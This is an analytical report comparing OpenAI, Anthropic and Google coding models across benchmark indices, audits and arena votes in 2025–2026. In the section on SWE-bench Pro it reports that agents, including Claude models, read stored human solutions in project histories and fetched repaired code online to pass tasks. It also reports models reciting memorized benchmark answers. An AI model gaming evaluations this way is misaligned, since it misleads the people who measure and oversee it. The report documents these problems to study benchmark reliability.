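### A three-point lead that disappeared in six days

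Artificial Analysis ranks models together with their harnesses in its Coding Agent Index. It pairs GPT models with Codex and Claude models with Claude Code, runs each pair three times on every task, and averages the scores from three equally weighted tests.

When GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 67 points, compared with 70 for Claude Fable 5.1. The accompanying text, which OODA Loop reproduced in part, describes Astra as roughly equal to Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. A new text dated September 9 gives a score of 62 to both Astra and Fable 5.1.

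Neither model had changed. Artificial Analysis had revised the index in between, and several pieces of evidence show that the revision explains the new scores:

- Artificial Analysis had said beforehand that Terminal-Bench 4.0 would join the index "soon", in an announcement that the newsletter The Code reprinted.
- Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* dates version 1.5 to September. That version replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder 4.0, updated the DeepSWE test and changed how it graded a third test, on answering questions about code.
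- The September 9 text includes Astra's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Its three scores, 56%, 62% and 68%, average exactly 62.
- Older models fell too. Opus 5 went from about 67 to 60, and Muse Spark 1.3 went from about 67 to 54.

All the scores fell because the new tests were harder, but Astra's fell by five points and Fable 5.1's by eight. Terminal-Bench 4.0 probably accounts for most of that difference. Artificial Analysis ran that test separately, using the same harness for both models, and Astra scored 59% to Fable 5.1's 52%. A seven-point lead on one of three tests adds 2.3 points to the average.

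The two agents were probably close enough for the choice of tests to decide their order. Placed in a timeline, the two figures would wrongly suggest that OpenAI caught up between September 3 and September 9. Astra had a clear price advantage, matching Fable 5.1 at about 60% of the cost per task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 was three points ahead on Epoch AI's software-engineering index.

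The index had eight versions between May and November 2026, so its scores from different months can't show who was gaining. Comparisons within one version are safer. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that the new GPT-6.2 Astra did no better on the Coding Agent Index than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, mainly because it dropped 14 points on a test of questions about code, where it left key facts out of its answers.

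AI models from companies in the ranking also do some of the marking. In the November version, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna grades the quality of patches and answers, while Claude models check for cheating. If a judge gave higher scores to its own company's style, it could change a close result. Artificial Analysis publishes the questions and the judge's settings for the code question-answering test, so outsiders can at least check that part.

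### Grading a patch as a maintainer would

A patch can pass every hidden test even if no project would accept it. The nonprofit METR (2025) suspected that models do much better on work that a program can grade. That would help explain why, in METR's own research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle test tasks that take a person about an hour, yet developers in a trial worked more slowly when they used AI.

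Cognition designed FrontierCode to address this problem. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what they would merge into their own code. Cognition reports 81% fewer false positives (bad patches that pass) than on SWE-bench Pro. The figure is the company's own, but the method makes a large improvement plausible.

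Version 2.0 has 132 private tasks. A patch scores zero if it fails any essential check, and otherwise scores between 70% and 100%, depending on how many of the less important checks it passes. An agent may use the internet, but it scores zero if it looks up the project's original change. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition reports a simple pass rate for the earlier version, separately from the main score.

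A model's score can be well below the share of its patches that passed all the essential checks. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, so between 49% and 70% of its patches passed those checks. For GPT-6 Astra, which scored 42.8%, the range is 43% to 61%. Anthropic's lead could therefore come from more acceptable patches or from tidier ones. With only 132 tasks, the 6.3-point gap could also be chance.

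In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) added FrontierCode 2.0 to its general index and said 60% of the index now used private test sets or held-out answers.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, took a broader approach in November with GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields where the firm expects the strongest models to be most valuable. The fields include chip design, finance, biology and software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first at 19.3%, Fable 5.2 second at 16.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fifth at 10.9%.

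GPT-6.2 Astra's lead on GDPx is not good evidence that OpenAI retook first place in coding. Ten of the benchmark's fields are outside coding, which sometimes makes it a poor guide to coding ability. The same article's headline calls Astra bad at software engineering. Astra also leads Fable 5.2 by only about six tasks, and both models lose points when their safeguards block work in biology or cybersecurity.

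### Faults and leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified

The retests above relied on the benchmarks' own grading without checking it. In February 2026, OpenAI examined the grading of SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which covers 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

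The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function named get\_annotation. That name does not appear in the bug report, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the report. One task from SymPy came from a change that fixed three bugs in the same function. The model receives the report for only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

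OpenAI had picked tasks that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and the tasks OpenAI did not review may include others. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%.

A model that solved every other task and none of these 82 would score 83.6%. When OpenAI published the study, the best launch score was 80.9%. By September, 16 models on Vals AI's list had passed 83.6%. Opus 5, at 97.0%, must have solved at least 67 of the 82 tasks, which OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible even for an expert. Newer models may be better at guessing what a project's maintainers would have done, but a model could also pass an unfair test because it had already seen the answer.

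OpenAI found signs of this in its own model first. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from Django, the tests require a new option named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from the release notes for a later version of Django.

OpenAI then looked for the same problem in three companies' models. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it remembered. A further model judged the answers and checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and people reviewed the worst cases:

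- GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact repair for a Django bug from a fragment of the bug report.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in an astronomy library and quoted a comment from the original change word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its solution when given only the task's identification number.

This is strong evidence that all three companies trained on some of the answers. It doesn't show who gained most, because OpenAI did not publish a count of memorized tasks for each model. But the effect could easily be large enough to change the labs' order. The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved are worth 6.2 points, and no lab led a rival by more than 3.0 points in the launch scores on this benchmark between late May 2025 and February 2026.

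### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its contamination check had found fewer and milder cases in that benchmark, and no model could recite a complete solution. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

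An automatic filter first checked each task, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents built on Codex ran the tests and explored the code several times for each task, and then a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

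The faults were of four kinds:

- The tests demand details that the task never specifies, so correct patches fail.
- The task leaves out a requirement that the tests check, and a programmer could not reasonably guess it.
- The tests check too little, so incomplete patches pass.
- The task description points to the wrong behavior.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the book catalog Open Library. The task specifies a single space in some text, but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

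The human engineers and the agents agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI reviewed none of the 445 tasks that its filter had passed, so the real number of broken tasks could be higher. Lenient tests would be especially easy to miss, because when a model passes one there is no failure to investigate.

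### Stored solutions and the move to DeepSWE

SWE-bench Pro also had a simpler problem. The software package for each task included the project's full history, which contained the human-written solution, so an agent that could run commands could look it up.

CAIS found agents doing this in its own early tests and saw that they could also fetch repaired code from the internet. It hid the old history, blocked access to GitHub and published these changes, but warned that stronger models might find ways around them. Opus 4.6 still scored higher in CAIS's tests than in Anthropic's own, so stored solutions probably don't explain its good result there.

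In May 2026 the data company Datacurve published a broader audit. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve examined ten combinations of model and settings on 30 tasks, with three runs each. It put the rate of false passes at 8.5% and of false failures at 24%, and found Claude models reading the stored solutions. Datacurve released the audit alongside its own benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had an interest in making the older one look bad. But CAIS, which had no rival benchmark to promote, had found the same leak.

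DeepSWE's 113 original tasks cover 91 open-source projects in five languages. Epoch AI explains that Datacurve never added the solutions to the projects, which makes it less likely that a model has trained on them. The tests check what the program does, so a model can write the solution in any way that works. Agents have no internet access, and each model attempts the full set four times. In one task, the model must extend a small programming language so users can take every second or third item from a list.

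The ranking on *DeepSWE* at launch was very different from the one on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.5 scored 70%, plus or minus four points, GPT-5.4 scored 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54%. OpenAI's 16-point lead over Anthropic is large enough to pass the stricter 95% test even with so few tasks. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Opus 4.8 then scored 58%, cutting the lead to 12 points, just short of the threshold. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by more than ten points.

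In mid-June, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index because some models had copied stored solutions. The Decoder reports that the change raised GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, past Opus 4.8 at 73 and almost level with Fable 5 at 77. The index averages three tests, so an 11-point rise means that GPT-5.5 scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE than on the part of SWE-bench Pro that Artificial Analysis had used.

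DeepSWE also deserves some caution. *Auditing DeepSWE* checked the claim of originality for only one of the 113 tasks. The claim held for that task, but one task is a small sample. Artificial Analysis used DeepSWE for only about four months before switching to FrontierCode.

Other new tests from the same period did not settle the matter. ProgramBench, from researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard, tests whether models can recreate 200 existing programs. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated 3% of them well enough to pass at least 95% of the tests, and no other company's model did so for any program. The researchers used a Claude model to help choose the programs and write the tests, which might have helped other Claude models. On ITBench-AA, which has 59 tasks about diagnosing failures in computer systems, Opus 4.7 scored 46.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 45.8%, a difference of less than one task.

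### Did OpenAI withdraw the tests because it was losing?

The timing looks bad for OpenAI. In February, when it trailed Anthropic by about a point on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where it had just claimed the record. In July it abandoned SWE-bench Pro too. By then Anthropic held the top score, which OpenAI quoted as 80.3%. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* compares that with 58.6% for OpenAI's model.

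Such a motive could well explain when OpenAI looked for faults and which benchmark it recommended, but it doesn't make the faults less real. OpenAI's first study showed that its own model had memorized answers, and anyone can look up the Pylint and SymPy examples. CAIS and Datacurve had already reported the leak in SWE-bench Pro, and Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark.

The best independent evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro's maintainers, who removed 89 tasks in their October revision. Claude Opus 5 scored 79.2% on the old version (about 579 of 731 tasks) and 99.4% on the new one. Even if it had failed all 89 removed tasks, their removal would have raised its score only to 90%. The rest of the gain must come from repairs to other tasks or from a different setup. Either way, lack of ability is probably not why the model failed a fifth of the old test, since it solves almost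 everything on the revised one.

That supports OpenAI's claim that the test was broken, but the faults may not have helped Anthropic. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by a little under 160 tasks in June, and OpenAI's agents found 200 broken ones. In principle, the broken tasks could account for the entire lead, or for none of it if both models failed the same ones. OpenAI could have settled much of this by rescoring both companies' models on the tasks that passed its audit, but its article gives no such scores.

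### Which changes of lead hold up

The table compares the main lead changes in the launch scores with the outside evidence. The evidence supports a change if a retest shows a gap too large to be due to chance, or if several tests show the same lab ahead.

| Date | Change in the launch scores | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic ahead with the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Holds up against GPT-4o | 8.2-point lead in HAL's runs |
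| January to May 2025 | Five changes among three companies | Two probably hold up; the rest can't be judged | HAL and Vals AI list only one of the models |
| August 2025 | OpenAI passes Anthropic with GPT-5 | Tie | Order differs on public and private code |
| September 2025 | Anthropic passes OpenAI with Sonnet 4.5 | Tie | One point apart at Vals AI |
| November 18, 2025 | None; Gemini 3 Pro falls just short | Google did lead, for six days at most | 6.4-point lead at Vals AI |
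| Late November to December 2025 | Anthropic stays ahead with Opus 4.5 | Three-way tie | Three tasks apart at Vals AI |
| February to March 2026 | OpenAI leads on SWE-bench Pro | Tie | CAIS could not reproduce the lead |
| April to early June 2026 | Anthropic leads on SWE-bench Pro | No single leader | OpenAI well ahead on DeepSWE |
| June 2026 | Anthropic far ahead with Fable 5 | Holds up, but the size is uncertain | Large leads on two other tests, none on DeepSWE |
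| September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic split the tests | Tie | Order depends on the version of the index |
| November 2026 | Anthropic ahead with Fable 5.2 | Can't be judged yet | Too few tasks; OpenAI has a newer model |

The two lead changes from early 2025 that probably hold up are those to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and codex-1. Neither HAL nor Vals AI lists either model, so this judgment is based on the size of their leads. Claude 3.7 led o3-mini by 13 points, more than any model in the first table lost when Vals AI retested it. Codex-1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8.3 points, and Gemini's score fell the most in the retest.

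Fable 5's lead is harder to judge. SWE-bench Pro should count for little, given what the audits found. Fable 5 led by about 21 points on FrontierCode and 24 on APEX-SWE, but Cognition was involved in both benchmarks, so they are not fully independent. Cursor measured a lead of 8.6 points on its own tasks. On DeepSWE, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 69.9%. Fable 5 was ahead on three outside tests and clearly behind on none, so Anthropic very likely took the lead in June. A margin of 20 points or more is much less certain, and it may apply mainly to code that maintainers have to read and approve.

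The outside results for November lean towards Anthropic. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, and Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra was no better than GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent. A direct comparison of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on several hundred private tasks would be much better evidence than either result.

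## Composite indices and the length of each lead

Single benchmarks become too easy, change version or turn out to be faulty, so none can track the lead for more than a year or so. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can track it for longer because it combines many benchmarks on one scale. OpenAI had the highest-scoring model on the ECI for 663 of the 872 days between June 20, 2024, and November 9, 2026, Anthropic for 170 and Google for 39.

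That is almost the reverse of the launch scores on SWE-bench Verified, where Anthropic was ahead most of the time. Much of the difference arises because the general index covers mathematics and other subjects as well as software, and Claude models tend to do better at software than at the rest.

### How 41 benchmarks become one number

Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as a combination of 41 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the ranking, funded that paper, and some of its researchers helped write it. However, Epoch owns the index, publishes the code and uses no information about who made a model.

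Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows its central formula from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, which is its ECI. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the formula predicts the model's score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%.

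Epoch estimates the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties and slopes together. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models link their tests. If a third model took both tests and did much worse on one, that test is harder, and a good score on it counts for more.

Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index was new, Epoch found that five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long the task takes a person. By that rule, a model with a three-point lead can handle tasks about 50% longer.

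The index includes only models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. It lacks the specialized coding models codex-1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it has no general score for Claude Mythos Preview. Some scores come from the labs themselves, although Epoch adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit cherry-picking.

### What the ranges mean

Epoch publishes a 90% range around each score. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 in the September 2026 data, with a range from 159.3 to 165.8. The range covers uncertainty about the model's position relative to the two fixed models, which have no range.

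Ranges tend to widen with distance from those fixed points. GPT-5.1, which scored almost the same as GPT-5, has a range of 2.3 points, while Fable 5 has a range of 6.4 points. A two-point lead in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than a two-point lead in 2025.

Until November 2026, Epoch calculated the single set of values that best fitted the scores, then repeated the calculation on random resamples of the data to get the ranges. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) describes the replacement, which produces a probability distribution for each model. The new 90% range is easier to interpret because, given the data and the assumptions, the model's true score has a 90% chance of lying inside it.

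The new method also estimates the chance that one model is better than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. They report that switching to the new method moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

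Tim H (2026) makes a reasonable objection to how the new version handles perfect scores, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The formula can't produce exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces a perfect score with 99.9%. On a benchmark like ARC-AGI, 99.9% corresponds to an ECI of about 178, but 99% corresponds to only 167. A real model's ECI also depends on its other benchmark scores, so changing the replacement value would shift it by much less than 11 points. But the best models are the most likely to get perfect scores, and a shift of even two points could change which of them is first.

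### Company leads since GPT-4

GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no model since has led for as long. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months.

The table counts leads by company instead. It uses the scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in September 2026, with later figures for the last two rows. The opening margin is the gap to the best model from any rival on the day the lead began. The last column converts that gap into months of progress, using Epoch's estimates of 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and 14 points a year from then on.

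| Lead began | Company | Model | Days in front | Opening margin | In months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 352 | – | – |
| February 29, 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 40 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| April 9, 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 72 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| June 20, 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 200 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
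| March 31, 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| April 16, 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 216 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| November 18, 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 180 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| June 9, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 86 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| September 3, 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 67 | about 2 | 1.7 |
| November 9, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 before a near tie | about 5 | 4.3 |

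Two of these leads could be measured differently. Epoch dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to March 31, but developers could first use it on March 25. Counted from then, Google's first lead lasted 22 days, the same as its lead on SWE-bench Verified. Fable 5 was off sale from June 12 to July 1, 2026. Among models that customers could use, GPT-5.5 Pro led again for those 19 days, which cuts Anthropic's time in the lead from 86 days to 67.

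GPT-6 Astra probably kept OpenAI in front when Opus 5.5 arrived in the autumn, but the 72% probability leaves more than a one-in-four chance that Anthropic had already gone ahead. Fable 5.2 then scored 174 against GPT-6 Astra's 169. Eight days later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. Neither model met the standard that Epoch sets for its own employees on real work tasks.

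Leads appear to have become much less secure when they are counted by model instead of by company. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5, 14 models set a record, but there were only seven company leads. After o1, which led for 104 days, no model stayed first for more than 61 days until Fable 5.

OpenAI's new models mostly took first place from its own earlier ones. During the company's 216-day lead in 2025, first place passed from o3 to o3-pro, then to GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and each held it for between 42 and 61 days. The next long lead also involved four OpenAI models. More frequent releases shortened the individual models' leads without shortening the company's three long leads, which lasted 200, 216 and 180 days.

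### Which leads are larger than the uncertainty

One strict test asks whether the leader's 90% range lies entirely above the range of the best-scoring rival. Between June 20, 2024, and September 3, 2026, a company passed this test on 219 of 805 days, and that company was always OpenAI. The clear leads were:

- o1-mini's first 12 days in September 2024, before Google updated Gemini 1.5 Pro
- o1's first 69 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet
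- GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro's 103 days, until Gemini 3 Pro
- GPT-5.5 Pro's first 35 days in spring 2026, until Claude Opus 4.8

Ranges can overlap a little even when one model is very probably better. Gemini 3 Pro's range overlaps GPT-5 Pro's by 1.2 points, but if the errors in the two scores are independent and roughly bell-shaped, Gemini was still about 96% likely to be the better model. Vals AI's retest also put Google ahead that month, so this short lead was probably real.

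Fable 5's lead in June 2026 is much less certain. The same calculation gives it only about a 61% chance of being better than GPT-5.5 Pro. In an earlier version of Epoch's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro still led Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. By September, Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7. Neither model had changed, but Epoch fits all the scores together, so new results can change existing scores.

Under the earlier order of those two models, OpenAI's lead would have lasted 264 days instead of 180, ending when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic would then have led for two days instead of 86.

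Excluding OpenAI's expensive Pro versions also changes the margins, but every company lead since June 2024 still starts and ends on the same day. With them excluded, OpenAI's average margin for December 2025 to June 2026 drops from 3.1 points to 1.2, and Fable 5's opening lead rises from 0.8 points to 3.8. Anthropic's lead in June was therefore substantial for a developer who would never pay for a Pro model.

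### The software index

A single scale can't show that a lab is better at one kind of work than another. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilt the ECI to allow for several separate abilities and found four, including an ability to act as an agent that was distinct from scientific knowledge. The general ECI therefore may not reliably show how well a model works as a coding agent.

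Epoch's software-engineering version of the index, the SWE-ECI, is closer to this report's subject. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then finds the capability that best fits a model's scores on software benchmarks alone. A model needs at least two such scores. A model with a SWE-ECI of 167 does as well on software as expected of a model with a general ECI of 167.

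Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude models, including the recent ones, scored higher on this index than on the general one. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be fading, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had math scores within a point of their general scores.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the general index but trailed it on software. Lee gives Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164 on the general index, and 164 and 167 respectively on software. A record 170 in mathematics helped keep Astra first overall.

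September is the firmest point in the order of software leaders. For earlier dates, a rough reconstruction is possible by assuming that every Claude model did three points better on software than in general, as Fable 5.1 did, and that other companies' models did equally well on both. On launch day, the reconstructed order is:

- Anthropic was ahead with the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.
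- It was within 0.1 points of first place with Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.
- It was about a point behind OpenAI with Opus 4 and Opus 4.8.

If OpenAI's models also did two points worse on software than in general, as Astra did, Anthropic would have been ahead of OpenAI on all ten launch days. These assumptions are crude, because the software advantage surely varied from model to model. But they show that an advantage of ordinary size would be enough to explain why OpenAI led the general index for so long while Anthropic set most of the coding records.

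The order since June 2026 is less speculative. Fable 5 was already first on the general index, and its family is usually stronger at software. Astra then did not take the software lead. Fable 5.2 raised Anthropic's general score again, and Kan and colleagues found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software, although it came first on their broader test. Anthropic has therefore probably led on software since June 9, except perhaps while Fable 5 was suspended.

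Three points on the general index are worth about two and a half months, since the best score rises by 14 points a year:

3 / 14 × 12 ≈ 2.6 months

The SWE-ECI is scaled so that software scores rise at the same overall pace as general ones, whatever the real pace of progress in software. The conversion should therefore be about right for it as a long-run average. Over a few months, however, the best software score can rise faster or slower, for example when one family of models suddenly improves at coding. Fable 5.1's lead was worth less than two months if the best software score was rising by 20 points a year in September, but more than three and a half months if it was rising by 10.

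For the same reason, the SWE-ECI can show only which models are unusually good at software for their general level, not whether AI is improving faster at software than at other work.

### Are the labs equally good?

The general index lets us check whether the labs were equally good and only launched at different times. If they were, every new flagship model should beat a rival model released several weeks earlier.

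The next table compares each Claude model that raised Anthropic's best score with the best OpenAI model then on sale. The expected margin is 14 points a year multiplied by the age of that OpenAI model. The Fable 5.1 and 5.2 rows use rounded scores from later versions of the index, and the table compares Fable 5.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5.5 is missing because Epoch expressed its comparison with Astra as a probability.

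| Launch | Claude model | Expected margin over OpenAI | Actual margin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | +1.5 | −2.4 | −3.9 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +2.6 | −0.9 | −3.5 |
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | +1.4 | −4.0 | −5.4 |
| August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | +2.1 | −3.1 | −5.2 |
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | +2.0 | −3.1 | −5.1 |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | +1.8 | −0.3 | −2.2 |
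| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | +2.1 | −0.1 | −2.2 |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | +1.6 | −2.6 | −4.2 |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | +1.3 | −4.0 | −5.3 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | +1.8 | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | +2.1 | about +2 | about 0 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | +2.6 | about +5 | about +2.4 |

Until June 2026, Anthropic trailed OpenAI on the general index. Nine Claude models in a row each scored lower at launch than an OpenAI model released at least five weeks earlier. After adjusting for launch dates, Anthropic was behind by an average of about four points, or three and a half months. Some of the individual gaps are within the uncertainty, but nine in a row are very unlikely to be due to chance.

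The labs look evenly matched in the last three rows. After adjusting for launch dates, Anthropic was a point behind in June, level at the start of September and about two points ahead in November. None of these differences is larger than the uncertainty in a single 2026 score. OpenAI also did better than launch timing would predict once, when Astra came out two points ahead of a Claude model released only two days earlier.

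Anthropic has clearly gained on OpenAI since May 2026, but part of the jump in June came from selling a new, larger class of model. It had tested a model of that class, Mythos Preview, with selected organizations in April. If Mythos Preview had a general score, the catch-up might appear two months earlier.

The margins have not grown. OpenAI's daily margin over its best rival averaged 3.5 points during the lead that began in September 2024, 2.4 points during its next lead and 3.1 points during the one that ended in June 2026. Between June 2024 and September 2026, whichever company led was ahead by an average of 2.5 points, or a little over two months of progress at the recent pace.

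Fable 5.2's five-point margin was the largest opening lead since o1-mini's. Its score of 174 was about six points above the trend that Epoch AI had fitted in September, at the very top of the range Epoch expected for the next record. Some of that excess may come from changes to the index, because Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 between September and November without any change to the model. The margin would have been the first sign of a leader pulling away, but OpenAI closed most or all of the gap within eight days, too short a time to have trained GPT-6.2 Astra in response.

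## Developers' votes, surveys, usage and spending

From late 2025 to the summer of 2026, developers favored Anthropic's models more than expected from their benchmark scores. OpenAI then gained users quickly, and by December 2026 it led one of the best-known public votes on coding. The evidence comes from blind votes, surveys, usage records and revenue figures. These sources are all biased, but in different ways, so they are more convincing when they agree.

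### How votes become ratings

Arena, a company called LMArena until early 2026, runs the best-known votes. *WebDev Arena*, by Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, describes its first leaderboard for web development. A user asks for a web application, two anonymous models each build one, and people vote for the one they prefer. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, an app with errors still goes to a vote, so a model can lose because its program doesn't work.

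Arena then uses a statistical method called Bradley–Terry to give every AI model one rating. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of beating the other. The calculation uses all the votes at once, so it allows for the strength of each model's opponents and can compare two models that have never been matched against each other.

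On January 16, 2026, LMArena's *Code Arena* (2026) rated Anthropic's best model at 1510 and OpenAI's best at 1477. For a gap of 33 points, the formula gives:

1 / (1 + 10^(−33/400)) ≈ 0.55

Anthropic's model would therefore win about 55 of every 100 comparisons. On April 1, Arena (2026) scored the two companies at 1546 and 1457, an 89-point gap that implies 63 wins in 100 for the higher-scoring company.

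Anthropic's leads in January and April were both larger than the published error ranges can explain. Allowing for those ranges, its expected share of wins was between 52% and 57% in January and between 60% and 65% in April, so its lead probably grew. Even in April, voters would have preferred OpenAI's model more than a third of the time.

### First place in the votes

When Willison wrote about the WebDev board, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was first, ahead of several Gemini models and GPT-4o. Google's updated Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place in May 2025, after Google had lost its lead on SWE-bench Verified to OpenAI. In November 2025 Arena moved the board to a new system, Code Arena, so ratings from before and after the move don't form a single series.

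The table shows each company's best rating on five dates, beginning with LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025).

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic's expected wins against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 16, 2025 | 1518 | 1485 | 1481 | 55% |
| January 16, 2026 | 1510 | 1477 | 1467 | 55% |
| February 12, 2026 | 1567 | 1473 | 1449 | 63% |
| April 1, 2026 | 1546 | 1457 | 1456 | 63% |
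| December 4, 2026 (HTML only) | 1772 | 1854 | 1752 | 38% |

Anthropic's lead nearly tripled between January and February. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 as added on February 6, and Arena (2026) showed Anthropic 94 points ahead on February 12. OpenAI was at a disadvantage at first because GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 did not join the leaderboard until March 12. Their addition made little difference, and on April 1 five Claude entries still ranked above OpenAI's best.

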